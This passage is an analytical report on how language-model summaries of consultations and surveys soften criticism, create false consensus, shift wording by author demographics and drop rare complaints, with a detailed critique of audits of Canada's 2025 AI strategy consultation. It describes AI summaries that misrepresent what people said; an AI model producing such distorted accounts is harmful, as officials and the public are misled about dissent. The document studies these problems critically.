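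*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measures a form of softening by comparing the tone of Amazon product reviews and media interviews with the tone of AI summaries. For GPT-3.5 and the Llama models, the tone changed in roughly 15% of cases. The most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral, which affected 6% to 7% of these models' summaries and 21% of those by Phi-3-mini, a small model. So the models were more likely to tone down praise than complaints. These are old models and the reviews were mostly about shopping, but the result is a reason not to assume that softening always protects the organisation being complained about. In a consultation where most people are enthusiastic, it could make the majority sound lukewarm.

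Aghaebe and colleagues studied false consensus using film reviews. Critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting, for about 40% of the films. The researchers had models summarise the reviews either by merging them all into one text, a method called fusion, or by answering a series of questions about the reviews and then summarising the answers. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10.

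| Model and method | Shows disagreement (1–10) | Claims have support in the reviews (1–10) | Similarity to a human summary (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fusion | 6.66 | 8.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, fusion | 6.36 | 8.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B, questions | 2.66 | 4.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fusion | 1.18 | 2.16 | 0.83 |

The summarising method can matter as much as the model. Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model, showed disagreement almost as well as GPT-5 when it merged the reviews, but did badly when it worked from questions. Its merged summaries had better support in the reviews than GPT-5's but showed slightly less of the disagreement. Checking each sentence for invented facts would therefore not reliably catch false consensus. For example, "Critics praised the acting" has support in the reviews even if half the critics hated the acting.

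The last column is a reason to be wary of similarity scores. It shows BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare a summary with one written by staff at the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The best and worst summaries get nearly the same BERTScore, and the highest score in this table went to a method that hid most of the disagreement.

The scores for disagreement also have a weakness, because an AI judge produced them. In the DeliberationBank study, correlations between general-purpose AI judges and people never exceeded 0.4. Aghaebe and colleagues read the summaries for 50 films themselves and reached similar conclusions, but they had picked films on which the scores differed clearly, and they knew what they were looking for.

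### Identical comments from different people

A summary might also treat the same opinion differently depending on who seems to hold it. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, an abstract from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes a test of this on public comments to US federal agencies. At least ten agencies use models that have passed FedRAMP, a federal security check that doesn't cover fairness.

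The researchers have a model summarise each of 10,000 comments without any information about who wrote it. They then attach different profiles to the same comment, varying the author's age, gender, education, political affiliation and location, and have the model summarise it again. Since the comment stays the same, a consistent difference between the summaries must come from the profile.

In the researchers' initial testing, summaries used gendered phrases such as "She urges" only for women. The same criticism appeared as a "strategic flaw" in one summary and as "incoherence" in another, and the framing changed with political affiliation. The models averaged below 0.5 on an index that combines such differences, where 1 means that demographic details make no difference.

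The abstract interprets this as citizens' voices counting for less than half of what they should, which goes well beyond the evidence. "She urges" is a change in wording that may not affect what an official thinks of the comment. The index also needs a comparison that the abstract doesn't report. Models' output varies from run to run, so the researchers would have to summarise each comment repeatedly with no profile and subtract that variation. It is unclear how many of the 10,000 comments the initial results cover.

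The researchers say this happens because models guess a person's education from their writing style and favour professional language. That could be true, but this test can't show it, because every version of a comment has the same writing style. To test it, they would need to rewrite each comment in a different style while keeping its argument the same.

Agencies that store comments along with the author's details can leave those details out of the prompt when the summary doesn't need them. This won't remove every clue about the author, because people often mention their jobs, families and home towns to explain why a rule matters to them.

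### Better models and better results

In DeliberationBank, more capable models did not close the gap for unusual opinions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and GPT-5 both had gaps between 0.031 and 0.040, even though GPT-5's summaries scored higher overall. Li and colleagues found that larger models were fairer in four of the six model families they tested, but not consistently in the other two. The most advanced models tested in DeliberationBank, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

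One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues asked only for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not tell the models to include minority positions. A model that reports the main trends roughly follows that prompt. When GPT-5 merged reviews in the film study, it often stated both what most critics thought and what a minority thought, so stronger models can evidently keep dissent visible in some settings. Systems built to protect dissent try to do this reliably.

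In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), short AI statements generally covered more of the views held by a party's simulated lawmakers than the party's own press release did. AI agents played the lawmakers of six Swiss parties and discussed 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. A model then wrote a statement for each party of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, whereas the press releases had no length limit. The researchers grouped the simulated lawmakers by opinion and counted how many groups each text covered. The AI statements' advantage was larger for some parties than for others.

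A press release is a weak baseline, because a party writes it to persuade and has good reason to hide its internal disagreements. The lawmakers were also simulated, and AI agents don't disagree the way people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of agents the starting answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle. Among groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the AI groups, depending on the model's settings. On a more subjective task, the agents agreed less than people did. The Swiss statements might therefore cover more or less of the opinion among real lawmakers than the test suggests.

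AI summaries should be compared with ones people write, but DeliberationBank doesn't do this. It shows that AI summaries reflect minority opinions less well than others, but an official summarising 1,000 comments on one page would probably favour common views too. To find out whether officials or AI models lose more minority opinions, researchers could have both summarise the same comments at the same length, then ask the people who wrote the comments to rate both summaries without knowing which was which.

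## An audited case: Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

Most of these studies tested summaries that researchers commissioned and no government used. Canada's industry ministry, by contrast, used language models to analyse a national consultation in 2025, then published a summary and the responses together, so outsiders could compare them. Several did, but their checks have problems, and the most detailed audit has since reversed its best-known finding.

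### Thirty days and 26 questions

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry responsible, ran the consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to the official summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), it was the ministry's largest public consultation ever, with over 11,300 participants sending more than 64,600 responses to 26 open questions. The questions covered eight topics, from research and commercialisation to education and public trust. Separately, a task force of 28 experts submitted 32 reports.

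Most of the questions assumed that Canada should have more AI. One asked what support would make the country's AI companies "own the podium", and those on education asked which skills people need and how to improve their knowledge of AI. No question asked whether people wanted less AI, though they could say so. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, a statement from a Canadian civil liberties coalition, objects that the questions put economic benefits ahead of harms.

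More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against the process. The legal scholar Scassa reports in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the group behind the letter said it would boycott the consultation and set up its own. People who stayed away don't appear in the data, so comparing the responses with the summary can't show what was lost through their absence.

The ministry ran the responses through SimpleSurvey, a program that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it calls a classification pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff reviewed the output at several stages. Some wording in the published summary came directly from the pipeline. The ministry describes the result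 as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time" and says the process was months faster than traditional methods.

ISED says its reviewers made sure that the pipeline sorted at least 90% of responses correctly. The technology news site BetaKit pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the ministry did not explain how it defined success or publish its prompts. The 90% figure also covers only the sorting, not the selection of themes for the final text, the step at which laboratory studies found that minority positions lose representation.

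The ministry did think about minority positions. It consulted outside researchers, who suggested using the task force's reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". This could help find a technical point that only a few people raised. It would probably be less useful for finding the views of people who reject AI altogether, since most of the task force's topics were about developing AI and spreading its use.

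The summary came out on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026), and the record for the dataset of public responses has the same date (ISED, 2026). Researchers could therefore start checking the summary at once, which Scassa argues should be standard practice. Those who wanted to check Britain's vaping consultation had to file information requests and received little.

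### How the audit scored each response

The most detailed check, Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (April 2026), examines the official passages on two of the eight topics, education and public trust. Each passage has six sentences and about 100 words.

People could answer three questions on each topic, and Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text. After French texts, texts of under five words, near-duplicates and off-topic replies were removed, 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust remained. Most of these people wrote on both topics.

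The next step was to turn every text and every summary sentence into an embedding. A person's coverage is the similarity between their text and the closest sentence:

coverage = highest cosine similarity between the text and any of the six sentences

Suppose a parent complains that software companies use schools to collect children's data, and the complaint's similarities to the six sentences are 0.22, 0.31, 0.19, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.33. The parent's coverage is the highest of these values, 0.35. Using the highest value is reasonable because nobody expects every sentence to reflect every person.

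To get a baseline for the score of 0.35, Mahajan drew six people's texts at random, treated them as the summary, recalculated everyone's coverage and repeated this 2,000 times.

| | Education | Public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random texts | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |

To find out who had low coverage, Mahajan sorted the texts into groups with similar content, nine for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, named each group from its ten most typical texts. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average, a cut-off of 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust. The parent in the example would count as excluded.

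### Why the random texts did so well

Mahajan concluded that both official summaries represented the public worse than a random set of quotations would have. But the comparison favoured the quotations. A sentence in the official summary has about 17 words and often makes a single point, while a random quotation could contain someone's full answers to three questions. Other people's responses would tend to resemble it in content and structure, because they had answered the same questions.

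They would also resemble it in style. "I don't want my kids relying on this stuff" is probably more like another parent's complaint than like the ministry's phrase "cognitive dependency", even though the ministry's phrase covers the same worry. Rewriting the official summary in a neutral style and scoring it again could have separated style from content. Mahajan describes this test, but the main text of the April version doesn't give the result.

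A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, gave a weaker result. It treats the points for the responses and the points for the summary's sentences as two piles of sand, and measures how much work it takes to turn one pile into the other. On trust, the official summary's distance was 0.684, while the random summaries averaged 0.665, with a standard deviation of 0.024. If the random summaries' distances followed a bell curve, about one in five would have been further from the responses than the official summary was.

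In a later version of the paper, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage, though the difference was statistically significant only with some embedding models. The claim that Canada's summaries did worse than chance no longer holds, so anyone who quotes the figures of 9.1% and 8.0% should mention the revision.

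The later version also includes a more useful comparison. Mahajan took extracts from the responses, again no longer than the official summaries, and tested them on responses not used to choose them. The extracts had higher average coverage than the official summaries and did better for the people with the lowest scores. Some of the gain may come from style, since the extracts are in respondents' own words, but the result suggests that the ministry could have reflected more of the responses in the same space.

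### The people below the cut-off

In the April version, 16.9% of people counted as excluded on education and 15.3% on trust. These rates are very weak evidence about the summaries, because about 16% of values in any bell-shaped distribution are more than one standard deviation below the average. If the ministry had rewritten a passage and raised everyone's coverage by 0.1, the cut-off would have risen by 0.1 too, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

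The differences between groups are more informative. The table shows some of the groups with the highest rates, and one at zero for comparison.

| Topic | Group, as GPT-4o-mini named it | People | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
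| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Public trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Public trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |

Several other groups that broadly supported the policy also had rates near zero. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, the same groups did badly. In the later version of the paper, low coverage is again concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrust oversight, a finding that does not depend on the random baseline.

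Opposition to AI doesn't explain the whole pattern. Half the people in the group about transparency and regulation fell below the cut-off, although the official passage on trust begins with transparency. In one group of sceptics, only 0.7% fell below it. On education, the three groups with the highest rates account for about 397 of the 421 people below the cut-off, so at most 24 of the 304 people (8%) in a group called "Scepticism towards AI in education" were below it.

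The scores help to locate where something may be missing, and reading the official passages helps to show what. The critics of educational technology worried about companies exploiting data and gaining control of the technology that schools use. The official passage on education lists three concerns (job displacement, environmental harm and cognitive dependency), but neither of these. It also begins by saying that respondents "had a clear view" of the skills Canada needs. This looks like false consensus, because more than a third of the people (864 of 2,496) were in groups that GPT-4o-mini labelled as sceptical, opposed or critical, though those labels are rough.

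The passage on trust is fairer to critics. It reports that many people were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation, with penalties for breaking the rules. This reflects critics who think regulation could work, but it leaves out those who don't trust whoever would regulate, which may be why the group about distrust of oversight scored so badly. Many Canadians share this distrust. In a survey by the polling firm Abacus Data, cited by BetaKit, 52% said they did not trust the national government to protect people when it oversees AI.

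The audit also left out a part of the official summary that counts in the ministry's favour. After the passages on the eight topics, ISED adds that people were divided between optimism about AI and scepticism about its risks, and that critics warned of ethical, environmental and social harms. A minister who read that far would know there was a dispute, but not how many people were on each side. Someone who read only the web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, would learn less, because it reduces each topic to a few bullet points, and those on education list no concerns.

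Mahajan accepts that comparing embeddings cannot show whether a summary has excluded a point or fairly generalised it. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity may be modest even though the summary has included the point. A low score in the audit is therefore a reason to investigate, and the obvious way to do that is to read the responses. One person working at the pace of the British transport department's staff would need between two and nine hours to read the 173 texts criticising educational technology.

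### Short texts and unusual ones

Mahajan also estimated how a text's length and its distance from the centre of its group affect its coverage, holding several other features of the text constant. The shortest fifth of texts scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Texts far from the centre of their group scored 0.010 lower on education and 0.006 lower on trust.

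The penalty for short texts may partly reflect how the measure works. A comment like "Keep it out of schools" contains little information for an embedding to capture, so it might score poorly against any policy sentence, including one that reported the same view. The penalty for unusual texts is unsurprising, because a text that differs from most others will usually differ from a summary of them too. Neither result shows that a human reader would think the summary had ignored the people who wrote these texts.

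Assertive wording, such as "must" or "essential", was associated with scores 0.023 and 0.025 higher. Hedged wording, such as "perhaps" or "I think", was also associated with slightly higher scores (0.003 and 0.014). This is some evidence against the idea that minority views drop out because people express them tentatively. The paper's discussion lists direct language as a disadvantage, but its own results contradict this.

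People with low coverage on one topic often had low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 people who wrote on both, 154 fell below both cut-offs, whereas about 54 would have done so if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan worries that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of the way they write. But a person who rejects AI in schools will probably reject it elsewhere, so consistent opinions could also explain the overlap.

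### An accusation of bad faith

The April version's harshest claim concerns recall and precision. Mahajan used software to extract about 2,270 key phrases from the responses on each topic and 30 from each official passage, then looked for matches between the two sets.

| | Education | Public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the summary's phrases that appear in the responses | 76.7% | 83.3% |
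| Recall: share of the responses' phrases that appear in the summary | 13.2% | 18.2% |

High precision and low recall are normal for any short summary of a long record. Mahajan is therefore mistaken to expect roughly equal precision and recall from fair compression, and to call this gap "inconsistent with good-faith compression". Suppose the hospital's staff raise 500 different points and an honest analyst has room for ten. If all ten are accurate, precision is 100% and recall is 2%.

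If each of the summary's thirty phrases matched only one of the 2,270 phrases in the responses, recall would be at most 1.3%, so even the reported recall must depend on single summary phrases matching many in the responses. To test for bias, Mahajan could have compared recall for critics' phrases with recall for supporters' phrases, or compared the official passages with other summaries of the same length.

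The audit contains better evidence on softening. For each topic, GPT-4o-mini compared 20 matched concepts and judged that the summary had preserved 15. It judged that the summary had softened five on education and four on trust, mostly concepts about urgency, opposition or risk. The numbers are small and a language model made the judgments, but the results fit the earlier finding about which groups had low coverage.

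One of GPT-4o-mini's other judgments seems too severe. The official summary reports that people emphasised critical thinking and ethics over narrow technical training. In the closest responses, people wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI. GPT-4o-mini classed the summary's claim as a reversal of what people had said, but it looks more like another case of softening.

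### Models or officials

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise. The audit can't show that this is the cause, because it compares only the original responses with the published text. In between, the models sorted the responses and drafted text, staff reviewed and paraphrased the drafts, and someone decided to give education about 100 words. If the models' drafts had mentioned companies collecting children's data and an official had cut it, the scores would be the same as if the models had left it out.

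The published record doesn't show whether the use of AI caused the omission of the critics of educational technology, who made up 7% of the people writing on that topic. Officials working without AI might also have left them out. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Attard-Frost complains that the ministry did not disclose its criteria for classifying responses, its review procedures, or which passages a model wrote. Publishing the pipeline's first draft would help most, because outsiders could then see what staff had changed.

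### The experts' reports and their summary

The official summary also covers the task force's 32 reports. The law professor Geist tested that part in February in *An Illusion of Consensus*. He uploaded all the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked them for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with the ministry's version.

He found that the ministry had consistently softened the experts' advice. By his account, the experts argued in their reports that Canada was good at AI research but bad at turning it into products, and that it was losing influence by delaying. The ministry presented each topic as a priority to balance against the others. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage.

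The official text supports Geist's criticism on regulation. ISED reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined rules, and doesn't mention the dispute. But Geist goes too far when he says that the summary doesn't engage with government purchasing. ISED did report that experts wanted the government to be an early customer for Canadian AI and to modernise its procurement. It left out some experts' argument that grants protect companies from competition without bringing them customers, and mentioned grants only as something the experts recommended.

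Geist's method has a weakness, since he used AI summaries to check an AI summary. He also asked specifically for disagreements. The ministry may have given its own models different instructions, and that alone could explain why its version sounds more harmonious. However, Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry who looked through some of the reports himself, reached a similar view. BetaKit quotes him as saying that the experts' diagnosis was "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not."

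### A count of keywords

The official summary doesn't give the number of people who held any of the views it describes. BetaKit tried to fill this gap in April with *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its journalists listed words associated with four themes and counted how many entries in the dataset contained them. Words to do with economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words to do with harms in 34.6%. By theme, words to do with economic growth appeared in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

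The method is easy to understand and repeat, but it counts words rather than opinions. "Ethical" and "privacy" were on the list for harms, so a company promising ethical AI would count as worried about AI. Respondents may also have repeated words from the questions, which mentioned risks, investment and "ethically grounded" research. And one entry can count under both benefits and harms, so the near tie doesn't mean half the public is on each side.

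The ministry presented the topics in the same order as in its questionnaire, with AI adoption as the second major theme. BetaKit also suggests that this placement exaggerated the importance of productivity. The misunderstanding shows why counts matter, because readers who don't have them will look for other signs of what was important.

BetaKit asked the minister's office how the ministry had weighted the responses. A spokesperson did not answer the question, but pointed to the published summary and the data file and said that the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups and regions. The summary's conclusion does warn that it is not a "granular view" of the consultation.

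### From the summary to the strategy

Some demands became weaker between the body of the official summary and its conclusion. Scassa points out that respondents are described as calling for "meaningful regulation" in one passage and for strict regulation and penalties in another. The conclusion instead reports a "general consensus" that people's trust in AI rests on openness, accountability and strong governance. The supporting measures it names are standards for certifying AI systems, audits by independent bodies and programmes that teach people about AI. She considers these measures basically self-regulation unless a legal framework backs them up, and calls the consensus convenient for the government. The conclusion keeps one binding measure, strict liability laws, under the heading of security, but omits the penalties.

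The government launched the finished strategy on 4 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). In a message in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister acknowledges public concern about jobs, privacy, sustainability and trust, then calls the government's plan "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" and cites the 11,000 submissions. The official summary can't support that claim, because the ministry did not ask people to choose between approaches and published no count of how many wanted this one, a stricter one or much less AI.

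## What happens when summaries pass up an organisation

The hospital's board will probably receive the software's summary indirectly. Someone in the personnel department copies the main points onto slides, a director uses two of them in a paper, and the board discusses the paper. Each person works from the previous version and leaves something out. In Canada's consultation, a similar omission occurred within a single document, whose conclusion left out the penalties respondents had asked for.

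People in organisations passed summaries upwards long before language models existed, and they often did it badly. Any judgment of AI in this role should start from their record.

### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call the basic process "uncertainty absorption". It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion.

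Suppose a ward manager hears from several nurses that the infusion pump keeps stopping. One nurse is sure it is faulty, another thinks the battery was flat, and a third saw it happen only once. The manager reports "a minor equipment problem on nights". Her director can't tell whether the report is based on one vague remark or ten detailed ones, so he has to rely on what he knows of her judgment. The chief executive has never met her and doesn't know how good her judgment is.

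Some doubt will inevitably be lost in summaries, because no chief executive has time for all the evidence. But once a report leaves out the doubt, nobody higher up knows there was anything to check.

Messages also change for other reasons. *Organizational Information Systems*, a review of research on how organisations handle messages, traces distortion to either the limited abilities or the motives of the people involved, and adds that it can be unconscious. This distinction is useful for judging AI, because a language model has no promotion to gain by distorting a message but may still distort one when it has to fit 1,000 comments on one page.

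### A share lost at every level

The economist Oliver Williamson turned the problem into a simple model. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Part of his answer was that each extra layer of management loses some of what passes through it. If a share *a* survives each handover and there are *n* levels, then

share that survives = a^(n − 1)

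In the formula, *a* is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, but Williamson argued that information is lost in the same way as it travels up. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example with two handovers. If 90% of a message survives the first and 95% of the remainder survives the second, 85.5% arrives. The hospital has five levels (nurse, ward manager, head of department, director and board), so a nurse's message to the board goes through four handovers. If 90% survived each handover, 66% of the message would arrive, and if 80% did, 41% would.

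Removing a level of management removes one handover, but it leaves the remaining managers with more people to listen to and less time for each. If the second effect is larger, a flatter organisation loses more information than a taller one.

Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people retold a passage or redrew a picture from the previous person's version. After 18 redrawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. Even so, people often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

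Messages don't always deteriorate like this outside the laboratory. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour and found no sign of distortion as it spread. One likely reason is that people could ask questions and hear the story from several others, whereas Bartlett's participants had only one version. A rumour is also usually shorter than a passage of prose.

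The economists Marris and Mueller objected to Williamson's model on similar grounds, arguing that good monitoring could stop errors building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That is true, but the formula describes an organisation in which nobody checks the earlier copies. A director who doubts the third copy can ring the ward and ask for the first.

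A bigger problem for minority positions is that the model applies the same survival rate to everything. Suppose routine news has a 95% chance of getting through each handover, but modest reluctance to pass on an awkward complaint reduces its chance to 60%. After four handovers, the routine news has an 81% chance of reaching the board and the complaint has a 13% chance.

### Bad news and the people who carry it

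In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested how readily people pass on bad news. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While each of 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant should ring home, for either good news or bad. An actor playing that participant then arrived. All but one of the 36 told him there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% told him it was bad, even after he asked if they knew anything else about the call.

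Psychologists call this the mum effect. In a 1972 follow-up, it seemed to depend on whom the news affected. Everyone passed on good news to the person concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When a bystander came back to the room instead, 85% told them about the call and whether the news was good or bad. In a hospital, the person who needs to hear about a faulty pump may well be the person who chose it.

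The two main explanations for why people hesitate to share bad news are discomfort at upsetting someone and fear of making a bad impression (Dibble, 2008, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*). An experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, described in *The MUM Effect*, an article from the consultancy The Decision Lab, supports the second. Participants gave test results to someone on the other side of a two-way mirror. They were slower to deliver bad results than good ones only if they thought they were visible to the recipient.

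*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) supports the first explanation. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark. Their average reluctance to tell the friend, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if they had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame. But the students were imagining a friend, and concern for a boss's feelings is probably not what keeps most employees quiet.

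Studies suggest that ambition and trust affect what people tell their bosses. In 1962, William Read compared what managers in three American companies saw as their biggest problems with what their bosses thought those problems were. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurate the boss's picture tended to be, especially if the manager didn't trust the boss. In 1978, Charles O'Reilly reported laboratory and field studies in which people withheld more information from recipients they distrusted, particularly information that reflected badly on themselves.

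Superiors can make this worse. In a 1986 survey of over 300 public utility employees across eight ranks, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani found that subordinates distorted and withheld more when their superiors withheld information from them (cited in Hubbell, 2000, *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*). They counted summarising as one of four forms of distortion, along with withholding useful information, passing on only part of what one receives, and actively changing it. A summary stresses some parts of a message and shortens others, so a subordinate can use one to play down a problem without saying anything false.

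The 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster is a popular example of upward distortion. According to The Decision Lab, engineers put the chance of engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. These figures don't show whether each level made the risk look smaller before passing it on, or whether the engineers and the head of NASA made separate estimates.

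The best field evidence on middle managers comes from *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015), a study of a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. The company invited staff to submit ideas online, and a middle manager read each one and decided whether it was useful locally, useful to the wider business, both or neither. Ideas judged useful to neither went no further, and nobody checked them again.

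Across the 9,765 ideas in the analysis, managers in steeper hierarchies passed fewer up for wider use, although hierarchy made no difference to which ideas they judged useful locally. Some economists had predicted that managers with more superiors would pass on more, since someone above them would catch any mistakes. The company had only three main business units, so something else about those units could explain the result.

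In laboratory experiments by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, people became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed they had little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for passing on a bad idea played only a minor role.

The same feeling can stop people from speaking at all. Morrison and Milliken (2000) call this organisational silence and, according to Reitzig and Maciejovsky, argue that centralised decisions encourage it by making staff feel powerless. Direct evidence for this is limited. In a 2003 survey of 40 employees by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, hierarchy came up as a reason for silence in 20% of cases. If a nurse never mentions the pump because nobody acted on her last three complaints, no later summary can include it.

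### Summaries of summaries

Software can add its own levels of summary. When there are too many comments for a language model to handle at once, a common solution is to split them into batches, summarise each batch, and then summarise the summaries. The comments have then been summarised twice before any person reads the result.

Suppose the hospital's software splits the 1,000 comments into 50 random batches of 20. A batch summary reports a point only if at least two comments make it, and the final summary keeps a point only if at least ten batch summaries report it. Neither rule sounds harsh. Assume that each comment has an independent 3% chance of mentioning the pump. The chance that a batch summary reports the pump is 1, minus the chance of no mentions, minus the chance of exactly one:

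1 − 0.97²⁰ − 20 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹ = 0.12

On average, six of the 50 batch summaries mention the pump, but a point must appear in at least ten to reach the final summary. The pump gets there about 7% of the time. A point that 30% of staff raise appears in 99% of the batch summaries and almost always reaches the final one.

The two rules together require only 20 mentions, and the pump has about 30, so a single tally of all the comments with a threshold of 20 would usually have kept it. But about 17 of those mentions will each be the only one in their batch, so the first step drops them. A political party can lose in the same way when its voters are spread thinly across many constituencies.

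The 7% includes surveys in which more than 30 people happen to mention the pump. With exactly 30 mentions, the chance is below 1%. Sorting the comments by ward instead of shuffling them could reduce it to zero. If all 30 mentions came from one ward and filled two batches, only two batch summaries would report the pump, and the final summary would drop it.

The result depends heavily on the thresholds, as the table shows for 50 batches of 20.

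| Mentions needed in a batch | Batch summaries needed | Chance the pump survives (3% of comments) | Chance rotas survive (30% of comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A commissioner who looked only at the rotas would see no difference between these settings. Larger batches also help. If there were ten batches of 100 comments, and each batch summary still included any point mentioned at least twice, 81% of the batch summaries would report the pump. A rule that kept any point found in at least two of the ten batch summaries would almost never lose it.

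Real systems use less strict rules. A language model asked for the main points doesn't normally count mentions, so it might keep a single comment about a patient in danger. But it might also lose 30 such comments when it merges themes, as Consult's Scottish trial suggests. CAT's separate list of rare but important points should reduce this problem. The calculation shows how layers of summary can remove a point, but it doesn't measure how often these tools do so.

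Many current models could process all the hospital's comments at once, which would avoid the problem. Large consultations are harder to process this way. The responses CAT processed by the end of 2025 averaged about 40 words, and 100,000 responses of that length come to four million words.

Several experiments have tested what happens when language models repeatedly rewrite text, as in Bartlett's chains. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT shorten stories and then shorten the results. It favoured much the same content as people do in such experiments, including negative and threatening information and details that fit gender stereotypes. The bias towards negative information is encouraging for the pump, because it is the reverse of the mum effect. But the bias towards stereotypes could distort what staff write about one another.

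Jérémy Perez and colleagues ran longer chains and found that shifts too small to notice in one rewrite can accumulate over many. The drift was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. Amr Mohamed and colleagues had models translate text back and forth between languages. Errors built up along the chain, though tighter instructions reduced them. None of these experiments used staff comments or measured how often a rare complaint survived. An easy test would be to have a model summarise the same comments once in a single pass and once in batches, then compare which points reach the final summary.

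### Software for staff surveys

Culture Amp, which sells survey software to employers, offers separate AI summaries of the positive, negative and neutral comments on each question, according to its documentation. A question needs at least five "meaningful" comments, each with more than two words and a topic and sentiment that the software could tag. An earlier version of the documentation set the minimum at three. "Pump broken" would not count towards either minimum because it has only two words.

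Each sentiment has to reach the minimum separately. If a question about the new rota gets 40 negative comments and four positive ones, managers see a summary of the negative comments and none of the positive ones. In Culture Amp's example, an administrator notices there is no positive summary and takes this as a sign of what to expect. That is sensible for someone who knows the rule, but other readers might conclude that nobody had anything good to say.

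The software also classes mixed comments as neutral. If a nurse praises her team and then warns that the pump keeps stopping, her comment could end up in the neutral summary, which a busy executive would probably open last.

Readers can see three representative comments alongside each summary if there are fewer than 20 comments, and five if there are more. A software setting also lets administrators share the summaries while hiding all the comments. They may have good reason to, since a comment can reveal who wrote it. But hiding the comments is a form of uncertainty absorption, because the next reader gets conclusions without the evidence.

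Survey software commonly hides results for small groups too, so that managers can't work out who said what. Suppose four technicians maintain the hospital's pumps and the minimum group size is five. Their manager can't see a separate report on them, and their comments appear only in the results for a larger department, where four people are easy to overlook. Lowering the minimum would make them more visible but also easier to identify, so they might say less.

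Other products summarise only a sample of the comments. According to Energage's *How Advanced GenAI Transforms Survey Feedback into Action*, the company's software sorts comments by topic and takes a balanced selection from each, including rare topics. A language model then writes a short summary and rewrites it twice to add detail without making it longer.

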